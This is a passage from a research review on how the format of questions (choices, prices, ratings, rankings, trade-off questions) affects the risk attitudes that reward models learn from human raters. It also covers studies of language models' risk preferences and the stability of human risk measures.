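Tung, Wu and colleagues (*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, 2026) looked for this kind of distortion with simulated raters and a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. Some raters followed expected utility, while others weighted probabilities unevenly and disliked losses more than they liked gains. For the second group, a learner that also estimated these tendencies chose better actions, by the raters' own standards, than one that assumed expected utility. For the first group, the simpler learner did better because the extra parameters only made learning harder. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people, and developers won't usually know which kind of rater they have.

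### What one score per option leaves out

Some sets of answers can't be represented accurately by any scores, however carefully developers ask. In the earlier example of regret theory, a person preferred the P-bet to the dollar bet, the dollar bet to the cash, and the cash to the P-bet. Suppose 70% of labels follow each of these preferences. Each option is then chosen 70% of the time over one alternative and 30% of the time over the other, so training gives all three the same score. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is 70 to 30.

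Fang and colleagues explain the limitation by counting. A set of *n* options has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair could have its own probability, but only *n* − 1 score differences can vary independently. For 100 options, there are 4,950 probabilities and 99 independent score differences.

The scores also cannot represent some patterns much milder than a circle. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C about 90% of the time. Shubatt and Yang found that some pairs of lotteries are harder to compare than others. If A and C are such a pair, raters might prefer A only 75% of the time. Training on all three comparisons would then shift the scores to reduce the total error, which would change the predictions even for pairs the raters found easy.

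A single score also leaves out disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a distribution of scores instead, so that a wide spread can reveal hidden context. When they pooled labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the responses explained 0.53 of the variation, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate sets. They suggest training the policy on the low end of each distribution, which makes it avoid responses whose value is disputed. This is a form of risk aversion, but it comes from the developers' decision to use the low end, so raters who like risk would not make the policy less cautious.

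## What have experiments with reward models and language models found?

If choices and prices rank two bets in opposite orders, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the choices should rank the bets opposite to one trained on the prices. To test this directly, researchers could have people judge the same bets by choice and by price, train one reward model on each set of answers, and compare how the two models score new bets. Nobody seems to have published this experiment, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from comparisons of formats without bets, simulations of bets in a single format, and studies of how language models answer questions about risk.

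Some researchers have done part of the direct test. Shubatt and Yang collected the human answers it needs by having each participant both choose between lotteries and value them one at a time. They were studying people, so they did not train a reward model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained reward functions on answers to differently worded questions, but every question asked for a choice between two paths.

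In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a risk attitude learned in one format carries over to others. They wanted an agent that values a coin flip for 100 dollars at exactly 38 dollars. They trained four open models on menus of gambles with stated odds, using either 1,000 worked answers or 600 pairs of answers with the suitably cautious one marked as better. They then tested the models in formats where they had to act through a software tool, where words such as "likely" replaced the numbers, or where there was no menu and they divided a budget as they liked.

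The menu-trained versions of two Qwen models made the right choice in only about half of these cases (46–57%). Versions trained on a written description of a risk-averse character, without any menus, did so in 90% and 95%. On two Gemma models, menu training worked at least as well as the description. When there was no menu, menu-trained models often still answered in their training template and put the whole budget on the gamble. So a model can learn to answer one kind of question cautiously without becoming cautious in general. However, the training answers came from a formula instead of from people, and the 600 pairs trained the model directly, without a reward model.

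### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, an early comparison of formats, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human ratings and rankings of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The questions were ordinary ones and involved no gambles. For ratings, people scored each answer from 1 to 7. For rankings, they saw two answers and picked the better one or called them equal. The table shows how the two formats matched up in 500 comparisons.

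| | Ranked equal | First ranked higher | Second ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rating | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave different results in 59% of comparisons. In most of these cases, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14% of all comparisons, or about a third of those in which both produced a winner.

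People also disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's rankings with the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side called the answers equal, and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings and rankings in the table agree about 63% of the time. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary noise accounts for much of the 59%.

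Lichtenstein and Slovic could rule out noise because nearly all their reversals went in one direction. The table cannot show a direction because the order of the answers is arbitrary. The explanations from Bansal and colleagues do not rule out noise either. They write that people gave denser answers higher ratings but preferred accuracy when comparing pairs. Yet in one of their examples, people comparing the pair preferred the denser answer, and people giving ratings marked it down.

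Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on each format. They had too few human labels, so they used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a now very old OpenAI model. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca, and people compared its picks with answers from another OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate.

| How people judged the final answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on rankings |
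|---|---|---|
| By comparing pairs | +5.3 points | +11.2 points |
| By rating each answer | +5.0 points | +4.3 points |

Each way of judging favoured the reward model trained on the same format, but the second row is weak evidence because chance could easily produce a difference of 0.7 points on 553 questions. It is safer to conclude that rankings had a clear advantage when people compared pairs and no advantage when they gave ratings. The pattern also appeared when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs before training, so it does not come only from the different training formulas.

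If the same is true of gambles, developers who collect choices for both training and testing could get good test results and never discover that their raters would put a higher price on the bet they didn't choose.

A change of format can also matter when it doesn't change how the options are ranked. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of language models that make bookings, tried four changes to the prompt on six models, such as presenting the options as structured data or asking for reasoning first. The changes affected how strongly the models favored one option over another, and therefore the dollar values implied by their choices, but not which option they favored. A reward model trained on such choices would rank the options the same way but could put different gaps between their rewards, and those gaps determine which risks a policy will take.

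### Gambles in a single format

Tung and colleagues studied gambles and reward learning together, but with simulated raters. In each scene, a robot could make one of seven moves, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each move 50 times among moving pedestrians and recorded five features of each run, including the robot's progress and any collisions. A simulated rater then compared two moves using all 50 runs of each, so its answers reflected the whole gamble rather than one lucky or unlucky result.

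Raters who followed prospect theory treated a loss that happened in 2% of runs as if it had about an 8% chance, or 14% in a more extreme group. They also weighed losses 2.25 or 3 times as heavily as gains. With these raters, the learner that estimated such distortions kept improving as it received more comparisons. The learner that assumed expected utility stayed worse, and more data could not correct its assumption.

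The learner that estimated distortions had a large advantage in the simulation because it used the same type of formula that had generated the answers. Real raters will not follow any formula so exactly. Tung and colleagues also measured success by the raters' own distorted values, so a learner did well if it treated a 2% risk as an 8% one, which developers may not want a robot to do.

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost 500 dollars, and stopping would mean a late fee. More people chose to stop than to accelerate, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was the better bet on average.

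The usual model of noisy choice cannot reproduce this result, because it never gives the worse option more than a 50% chance of being chosen. Prospect theory can reproduce it, and it predicted the drivers' answers better. In a second experiment, people stacked cups alongside a robot arm and finished more efficiently when the robot's model predicted that they would avoid risk.

These results could arise even if people don't distort probabilities. A 5% chance of a 500-dollar ticket costs 25 dollars on average, but someone could reasonably stop if losing 500 dollars is, to them, much more than 20 times as bad as losing 25. Kwon and colleagues were predicting what people would do, which is a different task from learning a reward from people's judgements of a robot.

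### Language models as experimental subjects

Several groups have recently asked language models lottery questions, as economists do with people. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. All twelve were risk-averse, though their degree of risk aversion varied almost fourfold.

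Buchanan and Foster then added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. Under the Bradley–Terry model's usual extension to three options, this should not change the odds between the original pair, but it did for every model. They scored stability from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds shifted about threefold. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. Their rankings of the investments were mostly consistent, so the instability mattered mainly when two options were close in value.

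These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Newer models with room to reason behave differently. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. Because the sure amounts went up one token at a time, a risk-neutral model would have a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5. The table shows how far, in tokens, changes of format moved the models' certainty equivalents.

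| Model | Which option came first | Sure amounts shown together or separately | Multiple choice, structured data or free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.95 | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change in the middle column is similar to switching between a price list and separate choices, which also affects people's answers. It moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by about 15% of the gamble's expected value and had no effect on the other three models.

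OpenAI's full-size models became steadily less risk-averse, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. They also became more stable. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both changes happened because newer models calculate the expected value and pick the larger number, which gives the same result however the question is phrased. In support of this, the older models were closer to risk-neutral when they were shown all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

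A model that looks risk-neutral in one lottery may not be in another. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral about gambles worth 10 dollars on average, but would give up about 8% of the expected value to avoid a gamble worth 10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10% to 24%. Who gets the winnings can also matter. Kimi K3 valued the token gamble at 9.6 when playing for itself and 7.8 when playing for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at 9.5 in both cases.

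In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles, either with stated probabilities or with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Leading models trained to reason, such as GPT-5.1, behaved much like a machine that always picks the higher expected value, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The correlations were below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Replacing the stated odds with past payoffs moved all the leading models away from expected value, the conversational ones by far the most, while people moved towards it. A developer who used language models in place of human raters would therefore misjudge how this change of format affects people.

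### Do lottery answers predict other decisions?

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested had a consistent risk attitude across very different tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a drone near obstacles, assigned urgency levels to patients and invested money. At each step they reported how risky the situation seemed and then chose an action. Sun and colleagues measured how bold the actions were at each level of reported risk, which distinguishes a model that fails to notice danger from one that accepts it.

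Five of the six models ranked in the same order of boldness on all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. If we include it, the correlation between the drone ranking and each of the other two rankings is only 0.33. Reporting the exception separately is reasonable, but the perfect agreement among the other five looks less impressive because the sixth was left out for disagreeing.

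These tasks did not include lotteries, which did poorly in a larger study. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and kept the 29 that were capable and consistent enough to measure. Each model answered survey questions about its willingness to take risks, chose between lotteries and sure payments, and gave advice on dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. The models also rated advice that other models had written.

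Models whose survey answers favored more risk gave riskier advice and preferred riskier advice from others, but their lottery answers predicted neither. In an analysis of about 44,000 pieces of advice, models recommended the riskier option five percentage points more often for each extra point on the seven-point survey scale. The study also tested two separate groups of people. The 254 who rated advice showed a similar pattern in their preferences, but for the 293 who wrote advice, neither surveys nor lotteries predicted how risky it was.

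It is odd that the surveys did better, because the lottery questions asked the model for advice, as the dilemmas did, whereas the surveys asked how likely the model itself would be to do things like go skydiving. Fish and colleagues found that models often treated lotteries with small prizes as maths problems, and that the most common score was exactly what maximising expected value would produce. They had to raise the prizes to at least 1,000 dollars before the models' answers differed much. Even then, most of Anthropic's models were relatively bold in the survey and relatively cautious in the lotteries.

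The survey result is not very secure. The five-point effect is only about twice its standard error, and models from the same company tended to score alike, so 29 models provide less evidence than 29 unrelated subjects would. But five newer models that Fish and colleagues tested afterwards roughly fitted the trend.

The findings of Sun and colleagues and of Fish and colleagues may be compatible. Flying a drone, sorting patients, answering a survey and advising a stranger all require a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, whereas a lottery with stated odds can be solved by multiplying the payoffs by their odds. If newer models solve lotteries that way, their answers will be very consistent but will be little help in predicting what the models do in tasks without numbers to multiply.

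A survey can predict which models are bolder than others without showing that any model acts on the principles it states. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models general questions about risk and then put them in specific situations. GPT-4.1's rate of favouring its stated principle changed by 47 percentage points on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 26. Both models are old now, and the study used only six general questions about risk, but the two kinds of question clearly elicited different attitudes.

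### Reward models, pretraining or prompts?

A language model may give a cautious answer because cautious raters shaped its reward model, because something in the prompt made it cautious, or because it is imitating cautious people in the text it learned from during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Commercial models differ in all these respects at once, so comparing them does not show which cause is responsible. Mikaelson and colleagues found that leading models grew more cautious as the stakes rose. They suggested that the models might be copying a human habit or that later safety training might have taught them to be careful, and their data fit both explanations.

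Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched both closely. This shows that training can set a model's risk attitude, but not that training on human feedback produced the risk aversion they had earlier measured in the twelve models.

Ge and colleagues came closest to separating the causes, by testing open models after each stage of training. Learning from preferred and rejected answers had no systematic effect on the models' choices between gambles. They suggest that reasoning and conversational models diverge earlier, when the models learn to imitate example answers. This is some evidence against preference data as the source of the difference, but it comes from a few open models and three pairs of gambles. The method also trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers, so we can't infer what a separate reward model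 would have done.

Prompts also affect the measurements. Kimi K3, for example, is more cautious on behalf of humans. An experimenter who asks a model for advice could therefore report a different risk attitude from one who asks the same model about its own winnings.

None of these studies of language models examined how a reward model scored gambles. A policy's answers are a poor substitute for those scores, because a policy that calculates expected values will give the same answers to lottery questions whether its raters were cautious or bold.

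## Which ways of asking give the most stable answers?

Newer language models give almost the same answer to a lottery question every time, but those answers do little to predict the advice the models give. People's answers can also be stable in one sense and not in another. Take a rater who says today that the bold patch is worth the risk. Their answer could be stable in four ways:

- Repetition: they say the same thing when the question comes up again soon afterwards.
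- Stability over time: they still say it months later.
- Agreement: they give an equivalent answer when developers ask for a price, a rating or a ranking.
- Prediction: the answer fits how they behave when a real risk is their own.

Researchers mostly measure stability with correlations across people. A high correlation means that the people who looked boldest on one measure also tended to look boldest on the other. It does not capture changes that everyone shares. If every rater became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect, but a policy trained on the new answers could behave differently.

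### Self-reports and gambling tasks over time

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures in one day. Some were self-reports, such as "Are you generally a risk-taking person?" Others asked how often people did risky things like smoking or gambling. The rest were tasks, most of them with real payments, in which people chose between lotteries, pumped up a balloon that might burst, or turned over cards that might cost them money.

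Six months later, 109 of these people repeated all the measures. The average correlation between the two occasions was 0.68 for self-reports, 0.65 for reported frequencies and 0.46 for tasks. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.68 means that about 74% of the people in the bolder half the first time are in it again the second time. A correlation of 0.46 gives about 65%, and chance alone would give 50%.

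The gap in correlation between the tasks and the self-reports doesn't seem to be due to people hardly differing on the tasks. When people hardly differ, small errors can change how they rank, which lowers the correlation. But scores on the tasks varied about as much, relative to their average, as scores on the self-reports did.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They combined 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents and estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error. In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies with gaps of up to ten years between tests.

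| Measure of stability or agreement | Self-reports | Reported frequency | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Correlation after five years (Mata and colleagues) | about 0.5 | not reported | about 0.2, lotteries only |
| Agreement with others of the same kind (Frey and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
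| Agreement with others of the same kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

There is much less evidence on tasks than on surveys. Of the 74,264 retest correlations that Bagaïni and colleagues collected, only 1,674 came from tasks. The averages also combine very different reliabilities, such as 0.91 for reports of smoking and 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour. Smoking is a habit and an addiction, so its stability is not all due to a stable attitude to risk.

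The different kinds of measure agreed very little with each other. In Frey and colleagues' data, self-reports and tasks correlated at 0.06 on average. Bagaïni and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 or less between any two of the three kinds of measure.

Members of the Basel and Berlin team also compared six of the paid tasks. They called a person risk-averse if they took less risk than someone maximising expected value would, and risk-seeking if they took more. Everyone was risk-averse in the balloon task, while 79% were risk-seeking in the card task. Only 13% of people got the same label in all six tasks, and shuffling the labels at random would have given 9%. How people ranked against each other in risk-taking was barely more consistent, with correlations between tasks ranging from 0.06 to 0.34.

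Fitting prospect theory to people's answers did not reveal preferences that were more stable than the answers themselves. The typical person weighed losses 1.36 and 1.64 times as heavily as gains in two sets of lotteries, but only 0.43 times as heavily in the card task. Mata and colleagues likewise report that correlations between tasks were no higher when researchers compared the parameters of decision theories instead of raw choices.

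Self-reports are clearly the more stable of the two, but developers can't do much with them because reward models need people's judgements of options, not of themselves. A person who rates their willingness to take risks as 7 out of 10 hasn't said whether an 80% chance of a complete repair is good enough.

### How much of the disagreement is error?

Random error lowers the correlation between two measures even when they capture the same attitude. If the errors are independent,

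$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1\times\text{reliability}_2}.$$

Because of measurement error, two tasks with a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 would show a correlation of only 0.3. In 2019 the economists Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv proposed having each person do two versions of every task. Researchers then use each version to correct the error in the other. Among 819 students, this raised the correlations between four measures of risk attitude from 0.13–0.47 to 0.19–0.71.

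Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, applied the correction to 4,282 Dutch workers. They used three kinds of price list, four self-reports, and a task in which people divided 75 euros between an earlier sure payment and a later uncertain one.

| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
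| Two kinds of price list | 0.29–0.45 | 0.60–0.88 |
| Price list and the 75-euro task | 0.20–0.22 | 0.30–0.39 |
| Two self-reports | 0.35–0.62 | 0.53–0.94 |
| Self-report and any task | 0.07–0.26 | 0.11–0.39 |

The size of the correction also shows how noisy each measure was. It implies that answers to two versions of the same kind of price list, completed in one sitting, correlated at only about 0.5. Answers to the same self-report question in the May and June waves of the survey correlated at about 0.65.

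So people's answers on the different price lists match much better than they first appear to. It is less certain that this match reflects their attitudes to risk, because the correction assumes that a person's errors on two versions are unrelated. Someone who tends to switch sides near the middle of any list will do it on both versions, and the corrected result will then include that habit as part of their risk attitude. This is a serious worry because there is evidence that uncertain answers drift towards the middle of a scale. The habit would also help explain why the corrected list results match the 75-euro task so much less well, although that task involves waiting as well as risk.

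The link between self-reports and tasks stays weak even after correcting for measurement error. Putting Frey and colleagues' averages into the formula raises their correlation of 0.06 only to about 0.11. They corrected each pair of measures separately and still found a clear gap. In Bagaïni and colleagues' analysis, reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. It mattered more whether both measures were of the same kind and concerned the same area of life.

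When Frey and colleagues combined several lottery tasks into one score, it was hardly more stable over six months than the separate tasks were. If error were the main problem with tasks, averaging several of them should help a lot. By the standard formula, five interchangeable tasks, each with a reliability of 0.25, would together reach about 0.62, the same level as a self-report.

### Do the answers match what people do?

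Bokern and colleagues compared people's answers with official records of their savings, investments, debts and employment, and with their own reports of how well they followed COVID-19 advice on distancing and handwashing. Each self-report measure was significantly related to at least six of these seven outcomes, while each task was significantly related to between one and three.

The associations also differed greatly in size. People who were one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to own investments, which 30% of the whole sample owned. The corresponding differences for the price lists were 1 or 2 points and not significant. People who were one standard deviation more willing to take career risks were 12 points more likely to be self-employed.

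These associations are not forecasts, because the financial and employment records date from January 2020, before anyone answered the questions. A self-employed person may well describe themselves as willing to take career risks because they are self-employed, but nobody would fill in a price list with their job in mind. This gives the self-reports an unfair advantage, though it is hard to say how much of the gap it explains.

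Misunderstanding explains some of the price lists' weak connection with real outcomes. Among the 1,114 people who made no mistakes and said the instructions were completely clear, those who scored one standard deviation bolder on one of the price lists were 10 percentage points more likely to own investments. The same difference on the financial self-report went with a 13-point increase. The estimate for the list is about half as precise, and the lists still had little connection with the other outcomes. Even so, the result suggests that a price list may measure something real in people who understand it well.

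Few studies have measured risk attitudes first and checked objective outcomes later. Mata and colleagues found some in which self-reports or reports by acquaintances predicted outcomes such as drug use and financial security, but many of these studies measured related traits instead of risk attitude. They found no comparable studies for tasks.

### Is a price list just a stack of choices?

Each row of a price list is a choice between a lottery and another option. In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2019) found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment significantly more often when the choice was part of a list, even though the other rows should not change a person's answer.

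Freeman and colleagues suggest that people may take more risk in choice lists because one row is chosen at random for payment, which can distort the answers of people who violate independence. *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking* (Freeman and Mayraz, 2018) tested this by removing the random draw and telling people in advance which row would count. People still took more risk in the list, so the layout itself must have some effect.

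Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated Decisions*, changed the layout but kept the random payment. People answered the row of interest differently when all the rows appeared together than when it was the only row. The study found no such difference when the rows appeared on separate screens in random order, but with only about 60 participants per version, it may have missed a modest one.

Separate screens also produced more multiple switching, in which a person chooses 20 dollars over a lottery but then chooses the same lottery over 30 dollars. Brown and Healy conclude that these inconsistencies must lie in people's preferences, since the payment rule was working properly, but ordinary mistakes would produce the same pattern. On a full list, people can see their earlier answers and make later ones match, so a list can make them look more consistent than they would be if they answered each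 row on its own.

Some people may not want to be consistent. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva gave people lists of choices between two options and let them leave any choice to chance. Most people did so in most of the questions, and over very wide ranges of amounts. A rater who gives two different answers to the same question might therefore have made a mistake or might have no firm preference between the options.

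Lists have other presentation problems. Bouchouicha, Vieider and Wu, in *Choice lists and 'standard patterns' of risk-taking*, also found systematic differences between answers to lists and answers to the same choices presented separately. Jack, McDermott and Sautmann, in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, found in South Africa that the order of the rows changed what people seemed willing to pay enough to distort the conclusions.

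For developers, separate choices in random order seem safer, even though they take longer and produce messier data. The messiness is useful because it shows how inconsistent the rater is.

### Equivalents, rankings and trade-offs

Comparing certainty equivalents with probability equivalents is an easy test of consistency. A person who says that a 50% chance of 100 dollars is worth 25 dollars should later say that 25 dollars is worth a 50% chance of 100 dollars. In 1985 John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker asked people such pairs of questions and found systematic differences between the two answers. This fits Shubatt and Yang's finding that the two formats distort small probabilities in opposite directions. Neither format can serve as the standard for correcting the other.

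People can value a bet without naming a number by ranking it among several sure amounts. Its certainty equivalent, the sure amount they consider equally good, lies between the amounts ranked just above and below it. Ian Bateman, Brett Day, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden reported in 2007 that ranking also distorted answers, but that preference reversals became much weaker once they controlled for those distortions. Ranking both bets together would be a poor test for reversals, because the higher-ranked bet automatically gets at least as high a price.

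Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe took a different approach in 1996. Their trade-off method lets people weight probabilities however they like and arranges the questions so that the weights cancel. Here is one example, in which the same fair coin decides both gambles:

- Gamble A pays *x* dollars on heads and 9 dollars on tails.
- Gamble B pays 100 dollars on heads and 25 dollars on tails.

Gamble A pays 16 dollars less on tails, so for the gambles to be equally good, its prize on heads, *x*, must compensate for that. For someone with square-root utility and no probability weighting, the loss on tails is √25 − √9 = 2 units of utility. The prize on heads must then be worth 10 + 2 = 12 units, so *x* is 144 dollars.

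The next question replaces the 100 dollars in gamble B with 144 and leaves both tails payments alone. The loss on tails is again 2 units, so this time the answer is 14² = 196 dollars. Now suppose the person gives heads a weight of *w* instead of one half. Their two answers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, satisfy

$$w\,[u(x_1)-u(100)]=(1-w)\,[u(25)-u(9)]=w\,[u(x_2)-u(x_1)].$$

After dividing by *w*, the step in utility from 100 to *x*₁ equals the step from *x*₁ to *x*₂. The table compares two people who have the same utility curve but weight the better outcome of a coin flip differently.

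| | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 144 dollars | 169 dollars |
| Second answer | 196 dollars | 256 dollars |
| Utility of 100 dollars and of the two answers | 10, 12, 14 | 10, 13, 16 |
| Certainty equivalent of a coin flip for 100 dollars or nothing | 25 dollars | 16 dollars |

Both people's answers are evenly spaced in utility. A researcher who assumed expected utility would misinterpret their certainty equivalents, concluding, for example, that 16 dollars has half the utility of 100 dollars for the second person, when it has 40%.

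Evenly spaced outcomes like these could give a reward model's scores the right spacing. For software patches, the outcomes could be measured in hours that the checkout page works normally. The method needs a scale like that because a rater can't adjust "a partial repair" in small steps until two gambles seem equally good.

Mistakes also carry forward. If the first person mistakenly says 160 instead of 144, their second answer will be about 215 dollars. The researcher will treat 100, 160 and 215 as evenly spaced, but the first step is about a third larger than the second. Paying people for their answers is also awkward, because exaggerating the first answer gets them better gambles in the next question. The cancellation only corrects for probability weighting, so answers could still drift towards the middle of whatever range the rater has in mind.

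### What raters of AI systems can reliably report

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that developers who know only which response in each pair is better can't always choose the best model, however many comparisons they collect. The proof is short:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts. One gives the better answer to a medical question, and the other gives the better answer to a question about style.
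2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. One of them cares more about the medical question, and the other cares more about style.
3. Comparisons of the answers are identical for both developers, so any training method must pick the same model for both.
4. The developers prefer different models, so the method gets it wrong for one of them.

The proof applies to error-free comparisons between finished responses. It does not cover choices between gambles whose outcomes are responses, and it leaves out the information about strength of preference that Bradley–Terry training is meant to infer from noise in the comparisons.

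A second theorem shows that stated prices solve the problem if each price exactly equals the difference in value. A reward model can then recover the size of every improvement from the prices, and training on its rewards picks the preferred model. The literature on preference reversals raises the question of whether people can state such prices.

The evidence that labellers can price responses is encouraging but limited. Five labellers priced more than 25,000 pairs of responses and reported that this took about 6–10% longer than picking the better one. In a separate test with 401 cases, labellers judged the responses to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the model they preferred in 90% of cases, compared with 83% for training on choices.

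The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. The published percentages imply that only prices were right in 32 of these and only choices in 4, while the labeller had no preference between the models in the other 12. Prices were clearly better at matching a person's overall choice, but this doesn't show that the person would name the same prices next week. None of the paper's three data-quality checks involved asking anyone the same question twice.

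*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* used the human prices to train a full chatbot, with modest benefits. On new examples, the price-trained and choice-trained models favoured the better response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each example by its price widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The price-trained model did worse where responses differed only in style, which is reasonable if labellers would pay little for style.

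Developers can, with less effort, ask raters whether one response is "much" or "slightly" better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few projects to measure whether raters repeat such judgements. Ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called one response "much" better, and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly" better.

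This makes sense, since people should waver more over close calls, but the difference between 74% and 59% could easily be chance with so few answers. The 59% is also better than it looks, because raters could call two responses about the same, and doing so the second time counted as a failure to repeat. The project still left out the "slightly" better pairs when it trained and tested its reward model, leaving 291 comparisons. Excluding them is risky for a model that will face gambles, because weak preferences help determine the spacing between scores.

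In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether signals of strength improve a reward model. Their method trains the model to put larger gaps between the scores of pairs with stronger preferences. They used comparisons from 227 crowdworkers, with four judgements of each pair, and tested the reward models on a separate benchmark:

| Signal of strength | Effect on the benchmark score |
|---|---|
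| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 points higher |
| Rater says "clear" or "slight" preference | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Response time | No useful signal |

Response times may have done badly because the raters also had to explain their choices and judge several other qualities of each response, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. Response times might do better with a simpler task. Agreement among raters did best, but it requires several people to judge every pair.

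The benchmark doesn't contain gambles, and none of these tests of AI feedback asked raters to judge a risk. The closing table compares the formats. Correlations measure how consistently people keep their rank order, while percentages measure how often they repeat an answer, so they aren't directly comparable. "No figure" marks cells where the studies described so far provide no usable evidence.

| Format | Soon afterwards | Months or years later | Agreement with other formats | Real behaviour |
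|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report of willingness to take risks | About 0.65 in two survey waves | 0.68 after six months, about 0.5 after five years | About 0.1 or less with tasks | Linked to at least six of seven outcomes |
| Single choice between lotteries | Same answer about 75–85% of the time | About 0.2 after five years, for lottery choices of all kinds | Often conflicts with prices | No figure |
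| Price list | About 0.5 between two versions | No figure | 0.60–0.88 with other lists after correction; more risk-taking than in single choices | Linked to one to three of seven outcomes |
| Probability equivalent | No figure | No figure | Differs systematically from certainty equivalents | No figure |
| Ranking of lotteries and sure amounts | No figure | No figure | Weaker reversals, after controls | No figure |
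| Trade-off method | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Price for a better AI response | No figure | No figure | Fits the labeller's overall choice of model in 90% of cases | No figure |
| "Much" or "slightly" better AI response | Same response preferred in 68% of cases after three days | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Response time for AI comparisons | No figure | No figure | No useful signal of strength in one dataset | No figure |

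## What can comparisons of gambles reveal about a risk attitude in principle?

Even if a rater never changed an answer, their answers might not reveal their attitude to risk, because people with different attitudes can answer a whole set of questions identically. An attitude is identifiable if unlimited answers of a given kind would be enough to recover it. Whether an attitude is identifiable depends on the questions and on what the researcher assumes about mistakes.

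### Answers without noise

Suppose a rater satisfies expected utility and never makes a mistake. We offer them a guaranteed partial repair or a gamble with a 50% chance of a complete repair and a broken checkout page otherwise. If they choose the partial repair, we raise the chance of a complete repair to 75%, and if they choose the gamble, we lower it to 25%. If we continue this way, each answer halves the range in which the utility of a partial repair can lie, so ten answers locate it to within a thousandth on the earlier scale from 0 to 1. Doing the same for every other outcome gives the whole utility function, which determines the rater's choice between any two lotteries.

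Skalse and colleagues prove the equivalent result for agents that collect rewards over many steps. Error-free comparisons between lotteries over whole runs determine each run's total reward, up to an added constant and a positive multiplier.

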